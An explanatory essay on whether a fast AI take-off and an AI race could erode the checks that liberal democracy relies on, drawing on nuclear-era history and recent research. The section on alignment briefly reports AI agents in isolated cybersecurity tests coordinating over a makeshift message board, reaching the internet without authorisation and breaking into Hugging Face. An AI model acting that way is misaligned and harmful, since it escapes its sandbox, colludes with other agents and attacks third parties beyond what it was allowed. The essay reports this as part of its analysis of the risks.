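# How a fast AI take-off and an AI race could affect liberal democracy

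## What a fast take-off, an AI race and liberal institutions are

In a liberal democracy, voters choose their rulers in elections, while individual rights, courts and other independent bodies limit what those rulers may do. Its institutions developed when governing, policing and fighting all required large numbers of people to do the thinking. The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies now aim to automate much of that thinking, starting with their own research, and some researchers expect AI's abilities to grow very rapidly as a result. Researchers disagree about whether the limits on rulers would survive such rapid growth, especially if states and companies were competing to achieve it first. They disagree partly about how fast the technology will advance and partly about what those limits depend on.

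### The AI terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines as AI that outperforms the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In a fast take-off, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in months or a few years rather than decades.

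The usual reason for expecting a fast take-off is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, which yields better systems that speed it up further. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. Recent papers use the term in different senses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it for capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which can happen in equations but not in a physical process. An argument against the infinite version doesn't rule out the other, and years of advances within months would be enough to cause problems for a parliament.

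An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or controllers intend. Developers cannot yet count on this. Chan and colleagues recount a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alignment would not by itself protect anyone from a bad ruler, though, because an aligned system obeys whoever controls it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a dictator whom nobody can remove and whose army and police force are made up of drones and robots. These machines are perfectly aligned, since they follow orders with total loyalty.

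An AI race is competition among states or companies in which each fears coming second and so takes risks or drops restraints when it otherwise would not. Two laboratories that try to outdo each other are racing in this sense only if that fear changes what they are willing to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if shortcuts on safety bring faster growth, the most reckless competitor can pull ahead, and more conscientious ones then lower their standards to keep up.

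### Elections, and limits on the people who win them

"Liberal" here refers to limits on government, not to the left wing of American politics. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg, treats these limits as a second layer on top of elections. The first layer, electoral democracy, exists where elections are free, fair and recurring, all adults can vote, parties can form and compete on reasonably level terms, and the winners hold power in practice as well as in law. Liberal democracy adds effective checks on the executive by the legislature and the courts, and a rule of law strong enough to secure equal civil liberties.

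Either the liberal or the democratic part can fail first. A government might hold every election on schedule while running a secret superintelligence programme that no court or legislative committee can examine. The liberal part has then already failed, and the democratic part fails later if voters discover that the people on the ballot no longer decide anything important. A campaign that used AI to swamp the electoral rolls with false challenges would damage the democratic part first. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024), written before most of the present concern about take-off, sorts the possible effects into three groups: effects on what citizens know, effects on the machinery of elections and administration, and "foundational" effects on democracy's underlying principles, including shifts in the balance of power and wealth. The effects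 of a fast take-off belong mostly in the foundational group.

### What checks on power depend on

A check on power is any person, body or condition that can stop or reverse a ruler's decision, such as a court, a legislature, an election or an official's refusal. Constitutions set up courts and legislatures but cannot create the background conditions that make them effective. Three of these conditions matter for AI.

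Liberal institutions depend partly on rough parity in ability. Chan and colleagues argue that countries, firms and the separate parts of a government can restrain one another only if none of them is far better than the rest at planning and acting. A legislative committee can restrain a ministry because its members can, with effort, understand what the ministry is doing. Judges can tell a good argument from a pretext. Rival states deter each other because neither can be confident of winning. A large enough gap in ability would make these checks useless, even though all the formal powers would remain in place.

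Rulers also need many people to cooperate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that those supporters can abandon them. If machines did the work, officials could no longer stop a ruler by refusing to cooperate, and citizens would lose the economic leverage that comes from being needed.

Liberal institutions also need time to act. Courts take months over a case, legislatures sit in sessions, and elections come every few years. A late check on a ruler's decision still works if the decision can be reversed, but it fails if the ruler has by then achieved lock-in, meaning that an institution or a set of values has become practically impossible to change.

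A fast take-off most directly threatens the time institutions have to respond. It also threatens parity, because when each month brings more progress, a lead of a few months means a wider gap in ability. Speed has little effect on the need for cooperation, since soldiers who are replaced by machines can no longer refuse orders, whether the replacement takes two years or forty.

Competition puts pressure on cooperation. A government or company that keeps slower human staff in its decisions has reason to fear a rival that does not. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a gradual, voluntary handover to AI, which competitive pressure may drive whether or not people end up better off. Competition also leaves less time for decisions, because each review causes a delay that a rival may avoid by skipping it. Competition could either preserve or undermine parity. Several closely matched developers keep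 one another in check, but the danger comes when one of them wins, or when a government merges them in order to win. Either could cause power concentration, a shift of decisive control over a country or the world to a very small group.

### A century of technology in ten years

In the best-known argument about time, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

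A tenfold acceleration of technological change would matter because human thought would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to a century with the usual amount of technological change in which every human being is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this rule may help explain why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Elections are slower still, and at ten times the pace, a four-year presidential term would include forty years' worth of technological change.

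They argue that this could happen because AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency with which models use it about tenfold, so the number of AI systems of a given quality that the world can run grows about 25-fold. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a small share of research, but it accounts for most of the total's growth once AI effort matches human effort.

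Technology would advance more slowly than research effort grows, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones are made, and adding researchers in parallel makes each one less productive. Using a standard economic model that includes both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade needs research effort to rise about 600-fold, which is close to doubling every year. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, to allow for experiments and equipment that more thinking can't speed up. In their conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. This scenario involves no self-sustaining loop of improvement in AI software, which they consider about as likely as not, so their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence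 explosion.

That margin is less secure than it looks, because the conservative scenario assumes that better algorithms will still raise efficiency 10,000-fold over the decade after growth in the computing power used for training has stopped. Cunningham and colleagues observe that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power. Without any gain from algorithms, the scenario leaves only a thousandfold rise from extra hardware for running models, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. A tenfold gain from algorithms over the decade would make up the difference, so the argument holds even if algorithmic progress slows severely. Its starting point is more open to doubt, because MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match all human research effort within two decades, and they rely heavily on benchmark scores, which they acknowledge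 are not the same as real-world performance.

They worry about decisions that people would have to make in a hurry and could not easily undo. They do not claim that faster progress would be worse than slower progress.

### How an intelligence explosion might erode checks

Chan and colleagues address the threat to checks more directly in a September 2026 paper. They name the erosion of checks as one of three dangers of an intelligence explosion, along with change that outruns society's capacity to adapt and loss of human control over AI systems. The paper has twenty-two authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who have a stake in the industry they describe.

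They describe two routes that could upset parity and a third that could reduce the need for cooperation. First, a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten or take pre-emptive action. Second, people with privileged or secret access to the most advanced systems could use them against existing institutions, for example by persuading key decision-makers. Third, in the longer run, automating key state functions could reduce how much human cooperation anyone needs to seize or consolidate power.

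This part of the paper argues briefly from mechanisms, without a model or a worked case, and describes the impacts as uncertain. It also lists what might preserve the checks. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society longer to respond. Even generally superhuman systems might have to wait for scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulators. AI could speed up safety research and adaptation to new risks. Capabilities could spread to many actors instead of staying with one, and gains in fields where defence has the advantage could make relations between powers more stable.

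The spread of capabilities helps less when progress is faster. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. That gap is modest today, but if progress were ten times faster, four months would bring more than three years of advances at today's rate. Slow experiments and narrow expertise protect time, and diffusion and strong defences protect parity, but nothing on the list restores a ruler's need for other people. A government whose AI gave it no advantage over its neighbours could still use that AI to replace its own officials.

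Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to slow or constrain automated AI research, but they warn that a government could use a badly designed power to hold back every company except a favoured one.

### How fast AI is moving, and whether the loop sustains itself

There are many signs of rapid automation. In figures collected by Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about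 every three months since 2024. On some tentative extrapolations, AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. However, the Anthropic figures are the company's own, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, and success on benchmarks does not always make people more productive.

None of this establishes that the process is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without self-amplification, for example because other inputs are growing, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. In the second case, a legislature that waited for clear signs of acceleration would act only after self-amplification had begun.

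Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to test for a self-sustaining acceleration, by which they mean that AI alone is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, with no growth in human labour or computing power. They work with elasticities: the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress in algorithms accelerates unaided if

a + (b × c) > 1

where a is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. In traditional industries a is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find, so the product b × c has to make up the shortfall. If the total stays below 1, each round of gains is proportionally smaller than the last and growth fizzles out. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Machines might do all the research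 and still run into diminishing returns, or into a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available data that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the gain per point has been around 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon because the figure has been rising.

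Chan and colleagues accept that the threshold lies ahead, and ask what would happen if AI did all of the research. The answer depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical estimates for three subfields of AI research centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be running at ten times today's pace after about a year and a half. For two of the three subfields, however, the 90 per cent interval reaches below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, which Chan and colleagues concede may make r look higher than it would be with hardware held fixed. The best current reading is that the loop does not yet sustain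 itself, and that nobody knows whether full automation would change that.

### The condition of liberal democracy in 2026

Any shock from AI would reach liberal institutions that, on V-Dem's measures, are already weakening. Nord and colleagues count 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 45 in 2009. The number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56 over the same years. They see this rise as a bad sign because it reflects established democracies losing their liberal features while still holding elections. About 7 per cent of the world's population now lives in liberal democracies, down from 17 per cent in 2005.

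The United States accounts for much of the latest drop. V-Dem's 2026 report reclassified it as an electoral democracy after more than fifty years as a liberal one. Because the country has 343 million people, this moved about 4% of the world's population out of the liberal category. Nord and colleagues attribute the change to a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency during Donald Trump's second term. Their index of legislative constraints on the executive, which belongs to the liberal component of democracy, lost a third of its value in 2025, while the electoral components stayed stable.

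These judgements are contested. Stelter (2026), in *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*, a report for CNN, notes that right-wing critics deride V-Dem as "Soros-funded" because George Soros's foundation is one of its many funders. Others include the European Commission, the World Bank and the US National Science Foundation. Trump often says that news organisations and other institutions are biased against him. V-Dem's method also creates some uncertainty. It relies on the assessments of thousands of scholars and country experts, and it recalculates its whole dataset every year, so figures from different editions are not comparable. Countries near a threshold could fall on either side of it, and Nord and colleagues put the number of democracies of both kinds at 87, with a possible range from 74 to 95.

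The world's average score for liberal democracy, weighted by the size of each economy, peaked in 2000 and by 2019 was at its lowest level in over fifty years. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, so advanced AI cannot have caused that decline. If the scores keep falling as AI improves, that alone will be little evidence that AI is responsible, because they were already falling. Blaming AI for a particular loss would require identifying a decision that a court, a legislature or an official would otherwise have stopped, and showing how AI helped leave them unable to stop it.

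## What the nuclear arms race did to American democracy

The United States has already run one race for a decisive technology. It built the atomic bomb in secret because scientists and officials feared that Germany would build one first, and from 1949 it competed with the Soviet Union, which by then had its own bomb. During this race, Congress, the courts and officials lost the power to stop certain decisions. They recovered much of that power within about fifteen years, but Congress has never regained a say over the use of nuclear weapons.

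### Spending that Congress could not examine

The Constitution allows the executive to spend only what Congress appropriates, so a president normally has to explain to Congress what an expensive project is for. The Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the bomb, cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, and almost no one in Congress knew what the money was for. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders hid the funds in appropriations bills and told other members that the money was for the war effort and could not be questioned. One of these sums was $800 million. Only seven or eight legislators knew about it, according to Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

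More members of Congress knew vaguely about the Manhattan Project. In a memo to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, his deputy Patterson (1945) explained that the money came from funds for the Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production". When the War Department wanted more, its witnesses told a House subcommittee in secret session that a certain project required the large amounts, and described it only in general terms. Many members had also heard about the project from constituents, since it involved some 120,000 people. They could know that a huge project was under way, but they could not judge whether it was worth the money they were approving.

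As a senator, Harry Truman led the committee investigating waste in war production, the body most likely to uncover the project. Stimson persuaded him to drop his questions, and Truman did not learn the full story until he became president in April 1945. The press held back too. According to a story told to Statecraft, House Speaker Sam Rayburn saw one of the members who knew about the project talking to a reporter, took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it.

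Congress got most of this power back soon after the war. In 1946 it set up an eighteen-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and required the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee became unusually powerful, but the rest of Congress still had to trust what it told them, and critics came to think that it promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among ordinary committees.

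### Information that is secret from birth

The US Congress wrote the wartime secrecy into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims, but it gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and set up a programme to control scientific and technical information. A history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists describes the Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes ever to create a programme for restricting information.

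The restriction is unusually broad. "Restricted Data" covers information about making atomic weapons or producing the material for them, unless the government decides to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a weapon design at home has produced a secret. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty until Congress removed that punishment in 1969, and the U.S. Code still allows life imprisonment.

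The nuclear arms race deprived the United States of informed criticism from outside the government. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them three months later. Almost everyone involved in the debate had a security clearance, so the public learned of the decision without having heard the case against it.

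This check has only partly returned. The government has released a great deal of nuclear information since the 1950s, but the rule is still in force. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources. Other publications then printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court has ruled on whether Congress may make an idea secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

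### The decision to use the bomb

Presidential control of the bomb began as a restraint on the army. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 likewise put the weapons under civilian control and let only the president direct their transfer to the armed forces.

By the 1960s, a missile attack might come with half an hour's warning or less, leaving no time for Congress to meet. The rule that had stopped generals from using nuclear weapons on their own now let the president use them without anyone else's approval. No one can veto the president's order, though officers check that it is authentic and must refuse it if it is plainly illegal.

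Congress lost its power to decide on war, a check on the president that it has never regained. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees to continue, but a nuclear war could be over within the first 48 hours. In 2016 two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey, introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. It has not become law. Defenders of the present system say that deterrence depends on an enemy believing the president can respond immediately. That is a good reason for speed when missiles are already on their way, but a much weaker reason for letting one person start a nuclear war, because a president considering a first strike usually has time to consult.

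### Loyalty investigations

In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal employees. The fear behind them had a real basis. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, confessed in January 1950 to passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. But accused employees could lose their jobs on the word of informants they could not identify or question. By 1956 the government had dismissed about 2,700 federal workers, and some 12,000 had resigned.

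The investigations weakened a check inside the government by making it dangerous for officials to object. When the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, the charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Advisers who followed the case could see that advising against a weapon might later be used as evidence of disloyalty.

Other institutions eventually pushed back. The Senate censured Joseph McCarthy, the most prominent of the accusers, in December 1954. The Supreme Court limited summary dismissals to sensitive posts in 1956, and in 1959 it ruled for an engineer who had lost his clearance and therefore his job because of testimony from witnesses he could not confront. The courts took twelve years to restore this protection, which was too late for most of the people who had needed it. The Department of Energy annulled the decision against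 Oppenheimer in 2022, fifty-five years after his death.

### The garrison state that did not arrive

Some observers had expected far worse. In January 1941, before the United States entered the war, the political scientist Harold Lasswell argued in his essay *The Garrison State* that power was passing from businessmen, who specialise in bargaining, to soldiers, who specialise in violence. He thought this was happening in large part because of air power. Bombers put civilians in as much danger as troops, so a government would have grounds to organise its whole population for war. Lasswell expected the new rulers to be skilled managers and propagandists who would make work compulsory, replace contested elections with plebiscites and keep using the language of democracy. He considered this outcome probable but not certain.

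Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, asks why the United States did not become a garrison state. He examines how the country raised money and manpower for the Cold War between 1945 and about 1961, and directed resources into arms production, military research and defence industries. In each area, he finds a rival plan with real support that would have required more from society and created a stronger central state. Truman, for example, wanted universal military training for young men, but Congress refused to enact it.

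Friedberg gives two main reasons. The separation of powers gave opponents many places to block such plans, and Americans widely believed that state power needed limits. That belief helped anyone who could call a rival's proposal "statist", and it also restrained presidents. He accepts that the federal government grew a great deal, but argues that it grew much less than many influential people thought it must. Many opponents of a strong state were racists or isolationists, and he thinks that a complete victory for them might have been catastrophic for the United States and its allies.

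The political scientist Stephen Krasner had suggested a simpler explanation, that the United States had no need to become a garrison state because nuclear weapons allowed it to have "the world's most formidable military force even with a weak government". Friedberg rejects this because American leaders had other plausible strategies and the Soviet Union responded to the same weapons very differently. These points show that nuclear weapons did not make a limited state inevitable, but the weapons may still have made one easier to maintain, since Congress could refuse universal training more comfortably when the country had a nuclear arsenal to rely on.

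### Lasting damage to the Constitution?

Friedberg mainly examines how much the state took from society. The historian Garry Wills and the literary scholar Elaine Scarry examine who makes the decisions, and they are much more pessimistic.

In *Bomb Power* (2010), Wills argues that the Manhattan Project became the model for a new kind of presidency. The project had secret funds and answered only to the president. It worked, and later presidents wanted more programmes like it. Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 and in 1949 let it spend money without the usual public accounting. Because a president might have to launch nuclear weapons at any moment, the wartime emergency never ended. Wills complains that Americans now speak of the president as their own commander in chief, although the Constitution gives him command only of the armed forces.

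Scarry's *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) argues that nuclear weapons remove most of the consent that war otherwise requires. A conventional war needs a vote in Congress and then the cooperation of very large numbers of people, any of whom may refuse, while a nuclear war needs only a few people. In her view, this violates both Congress's power to declare war and the Second Amendment, which she reads as a rule for spreading military power across the population. She concludes that a democracy cannot keep nuclear weapons and should get rid of them.

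Wills probably attributes too much to the bomb. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus without asking Congress, and Franklin Roosevelt interned Japanese Americans when the bomb was still a research project. The world war and the rivalry with Moscow would have produced a large secret state anyway, and Congress pushed back in the 1970s by investigating the CIA and creating permanent intelligence committees. Scarry's reading of the Second Amendment is unusual, and the courts have not adopted it, but her point about numbers does not depend on it. That point is also compatible with Friedberg's history. Because the bomb required little from citizens, Americans were spared a garrison state, but they also had little opportunity to refuse and were left out of the decision to use the bomb.

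### When rivalry widened rights

For roughly a century before the missile age, a great power that wanted to win a military rivalry needed millions of people to serve, and it often had to give them something in return.

Technology made mass armies possible. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected the army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. In the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, those powers had between 1.6 and 1.8 per cent of their people under arms in an average year of war. In the twentieth century the figure was 3.4 per cent. Army sizes jumped after 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war. They found no general jump in 1789, although many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution. Before railways, wagons and foraging could not have fed an army of millions. Wartime armies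 after 1859 were larger by about two million men on average. Mobilisation fell again after about 1970, as missiles and precision weapons made huge armies less useful, though the evidence for this fall is thinner because the great powers have fought few wars since then.

Governments that relied on conscripts had a reason to widen the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni, in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), offer a theory of why elites would agree to this: men fight harder for a state in which they have a stake. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, looked for the effect in countries where some men still lacked the vote. They had 1,371 country-years of data and 47 extensions of male suffrage to poorer groups. These were the chances of an extension in a given year:

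| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the 11.9 per cent figure differs from the others by more than chance could explain. Conscription did not make women alone more likely to gain the vote, which is consistent with governments compensating the people they sent to fight. It also had no detectable effect on whether a country became a democracy in the fuller sense, or on whether a democracy suffered a coup. The research therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that men who faced death for the state gained votes, but that having a citizen army did not protect existing democracies. Even this claim rests on 47 events, and countries that conscript may differ from others in ways the data do not capture.

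Mass armies also affected taxes. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) compiled top income tax rates in twenty countries from 1800 to 2013 and found that mobilising for mass war raised them by 15 to 17 percentage points. Giving all men the vote did not raise them on its own. In Britain between 1913 and 1918, the tax on an income of £10,000 a year rose from 8 to 42.5 per cent, while the tax on an income of £100 rose from 5.4 to 9.9 per cent. A simple need for money does not explain the pattern, because the countries most desperate for money did not tax the rich most heavily.

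Scheve and Stasavage think mass war raised taxes on the rich because people considered it unfair to conscript the poor without also taxing the wealthy. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, labour organisations demanded the "conscription of wealth", and an income tax bill followed in July. In one version of the statistical analysis, nearly all of the increase in taxes comes from countries with competitive elections, but in another the difference between regimes could be due to chance. Dorr and Shin (2020) find in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it.

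This bargaining continued for a time after the bomb, because the United States kept its draft until 1973. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the country lowered the voting age to eighteen, and supporters argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

### A race for computing power

A race for superintelligence requires chips, electricity and relatively few specialists, so it resembles the Manhattan Project more than the world wars. The workers who built the bomb received wages but no new political rights. Scheve expects the effect of mass mobilization on taxes to fade even without advanced AI. In Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, he says that future wars are more likely to involve drones and professional soldiers than mass armies, and that we should not expect high top tax rates to return. Automated armies would continue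 this trend by replacing many of the professional soldiers.

Such a race would still make demands on the public. Data centres need land and power, and people who live nearby can object to them. A government that paid for the race out of taxes would need taxpayers' support, but so far private investors and customers have provided most of the money. Ingesson and colleagues' results suggest that being useful to the state in ordinary ways may not be enough to win political rights, since conscripts gained the vote in wartime, when they were risking their lives. Higher electricity bills are a weak basis for demanding such rights.

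Citizens would not necessarily lose rights they already have. The studies of mass armies explain how some rights spread, and Americans kept the vote after the draft ended. Rivalry can also widen rights by making a government care about its reputation. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end racial segregation in schools, partly because the Soviet Union was using it in propaganda to discredit the United States abroad. A country that wanted allies in an AI race might feel the same pressure, but only while it needed them. If it expected to win a decisive lead, it might stop caring what they thought.

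### Where the comparison breaks down

The American state commissioned, funded and owned the bomb, whereas companies are building advanced AI largely with their own money and selling it to the public. Wartime secrecy is harder to repeat when millions of people outside the government use the systems and can examine what they do. Congress also cannot stop the work by refusing to fund it, as it could in principle have stopped the Manhattan Project. An AI Manhattan Project, which some have proposed, would give Congress that power, but the power would be difficult to use because most members may know little about the programme.

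The other, more worrying difference is that a bomb cannot do administrative or police work. The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons is an extreme concentration of power, but it has stayed within one area of government because a warhead is useless for almost everything else a ruler might want to do. In 1972 Richard Nixon could have ordered a nuclear strike without asking anyone, but he needed officials to audit his political opponents. When his staff gave the Internal Revenue Service a list of opponents to investigate, the head of the agency, Johnnie Walters, took it to the Treasury Secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. If an AI system could have done the audits, Nixon would not have needed those officials to cooperate.

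## The proposal for one national superintelligence project

Some supporters of an AI race want the United States to build superintelligence through one national project, with the leading AI companies working together under government command. They fear that China will otherwise build it first and use it to spread authoritarian rule. Such a project would have much of the secrecy and concentrated command of the Manhattan Project. Critics reply that if the project won the race, the people in charge of it might no longer have to answer to voters, Congress or the courts.

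### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single national project in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published online in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), few people outside AI circles had heard of him before then. He now runs a $1.5 billion hedge fund that invests in AI, so he has a financial interest in the boom he predicted.

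The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a country with superintelligence would completely dominate countries without it, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. It compares this advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. The chapter argues that a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles before it used them.

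Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship enforced by obedient machines. He says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes.

He also thinks a long lead would make AI safer. A government two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were aligned, while one only two months ahead would feel forced to rush. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on Chinese AI. He considers a treaty before that point "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break it.

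A later chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner imagines the AI companies merging more or less voluntarily, rather than the state nationalising them outright. Their joint venture would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also argues for it, saying that private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal.

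### What became of the proposal

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of its 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported. The Commission advises Congress and cannot start a programme itself. It recommended that the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and give their supplies the highest priority rating in the defence procurement system. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the report described the United States and China as "neck and neck", but that phrase referred to emerging technologies in general.

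Congress had not created such a programme by October 2026. In early 2025, Axios (2025) found wide support in both parties for outcompeting China, but little support in Congress or the Trump administration for regulating the industry. The nearest official programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, using the Department of Energy's laboratories and data. It does not merge the AI companies or put the government in charge of building superintelligence.

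Other policies have gone against what Aschenbrenner expected. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a review of the essay's forecasts up to May 2026, also finds that looser export controls and commercial deals conflicted with the security response Aschenbrenner predicted. Trump does talk about AI as a race, and has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but so far he has left AI development to the companies.

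Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and he expected the mood in Washington to change only around 2026 or 2027. People outside government have already begun planning for a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, covers the security, ownership, funding and chain of command of such a project.

### How three months become thirty

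Supporters want to move early because a fast take-off could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose an American project is three months ahead of a Chinese one when its AI systems take over its research and speed it up tenfold. In the three months the Chinese project needs to reach the same point, the American project makes 30 months of progress at the old pace.

The table measures each side's position in months of ordinary progress, counted from the point at which AI takes over the research. It assumes that the rival's research also speeds up tenfold when the rival reaches that point.

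| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The rival is still only three months behind on the calendar, but each of those months now contains ten times as much progress, so the gap equals thirty months of progress at the earlier pace. It stays that size unless the leader speeds up again. Some people who expect one country to dominate think the gap could only keep growing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes their view that nobody could ever catch a leader who started with even a small advantage. This would require research to keep accelerating, and nobody yet knows whether it would.

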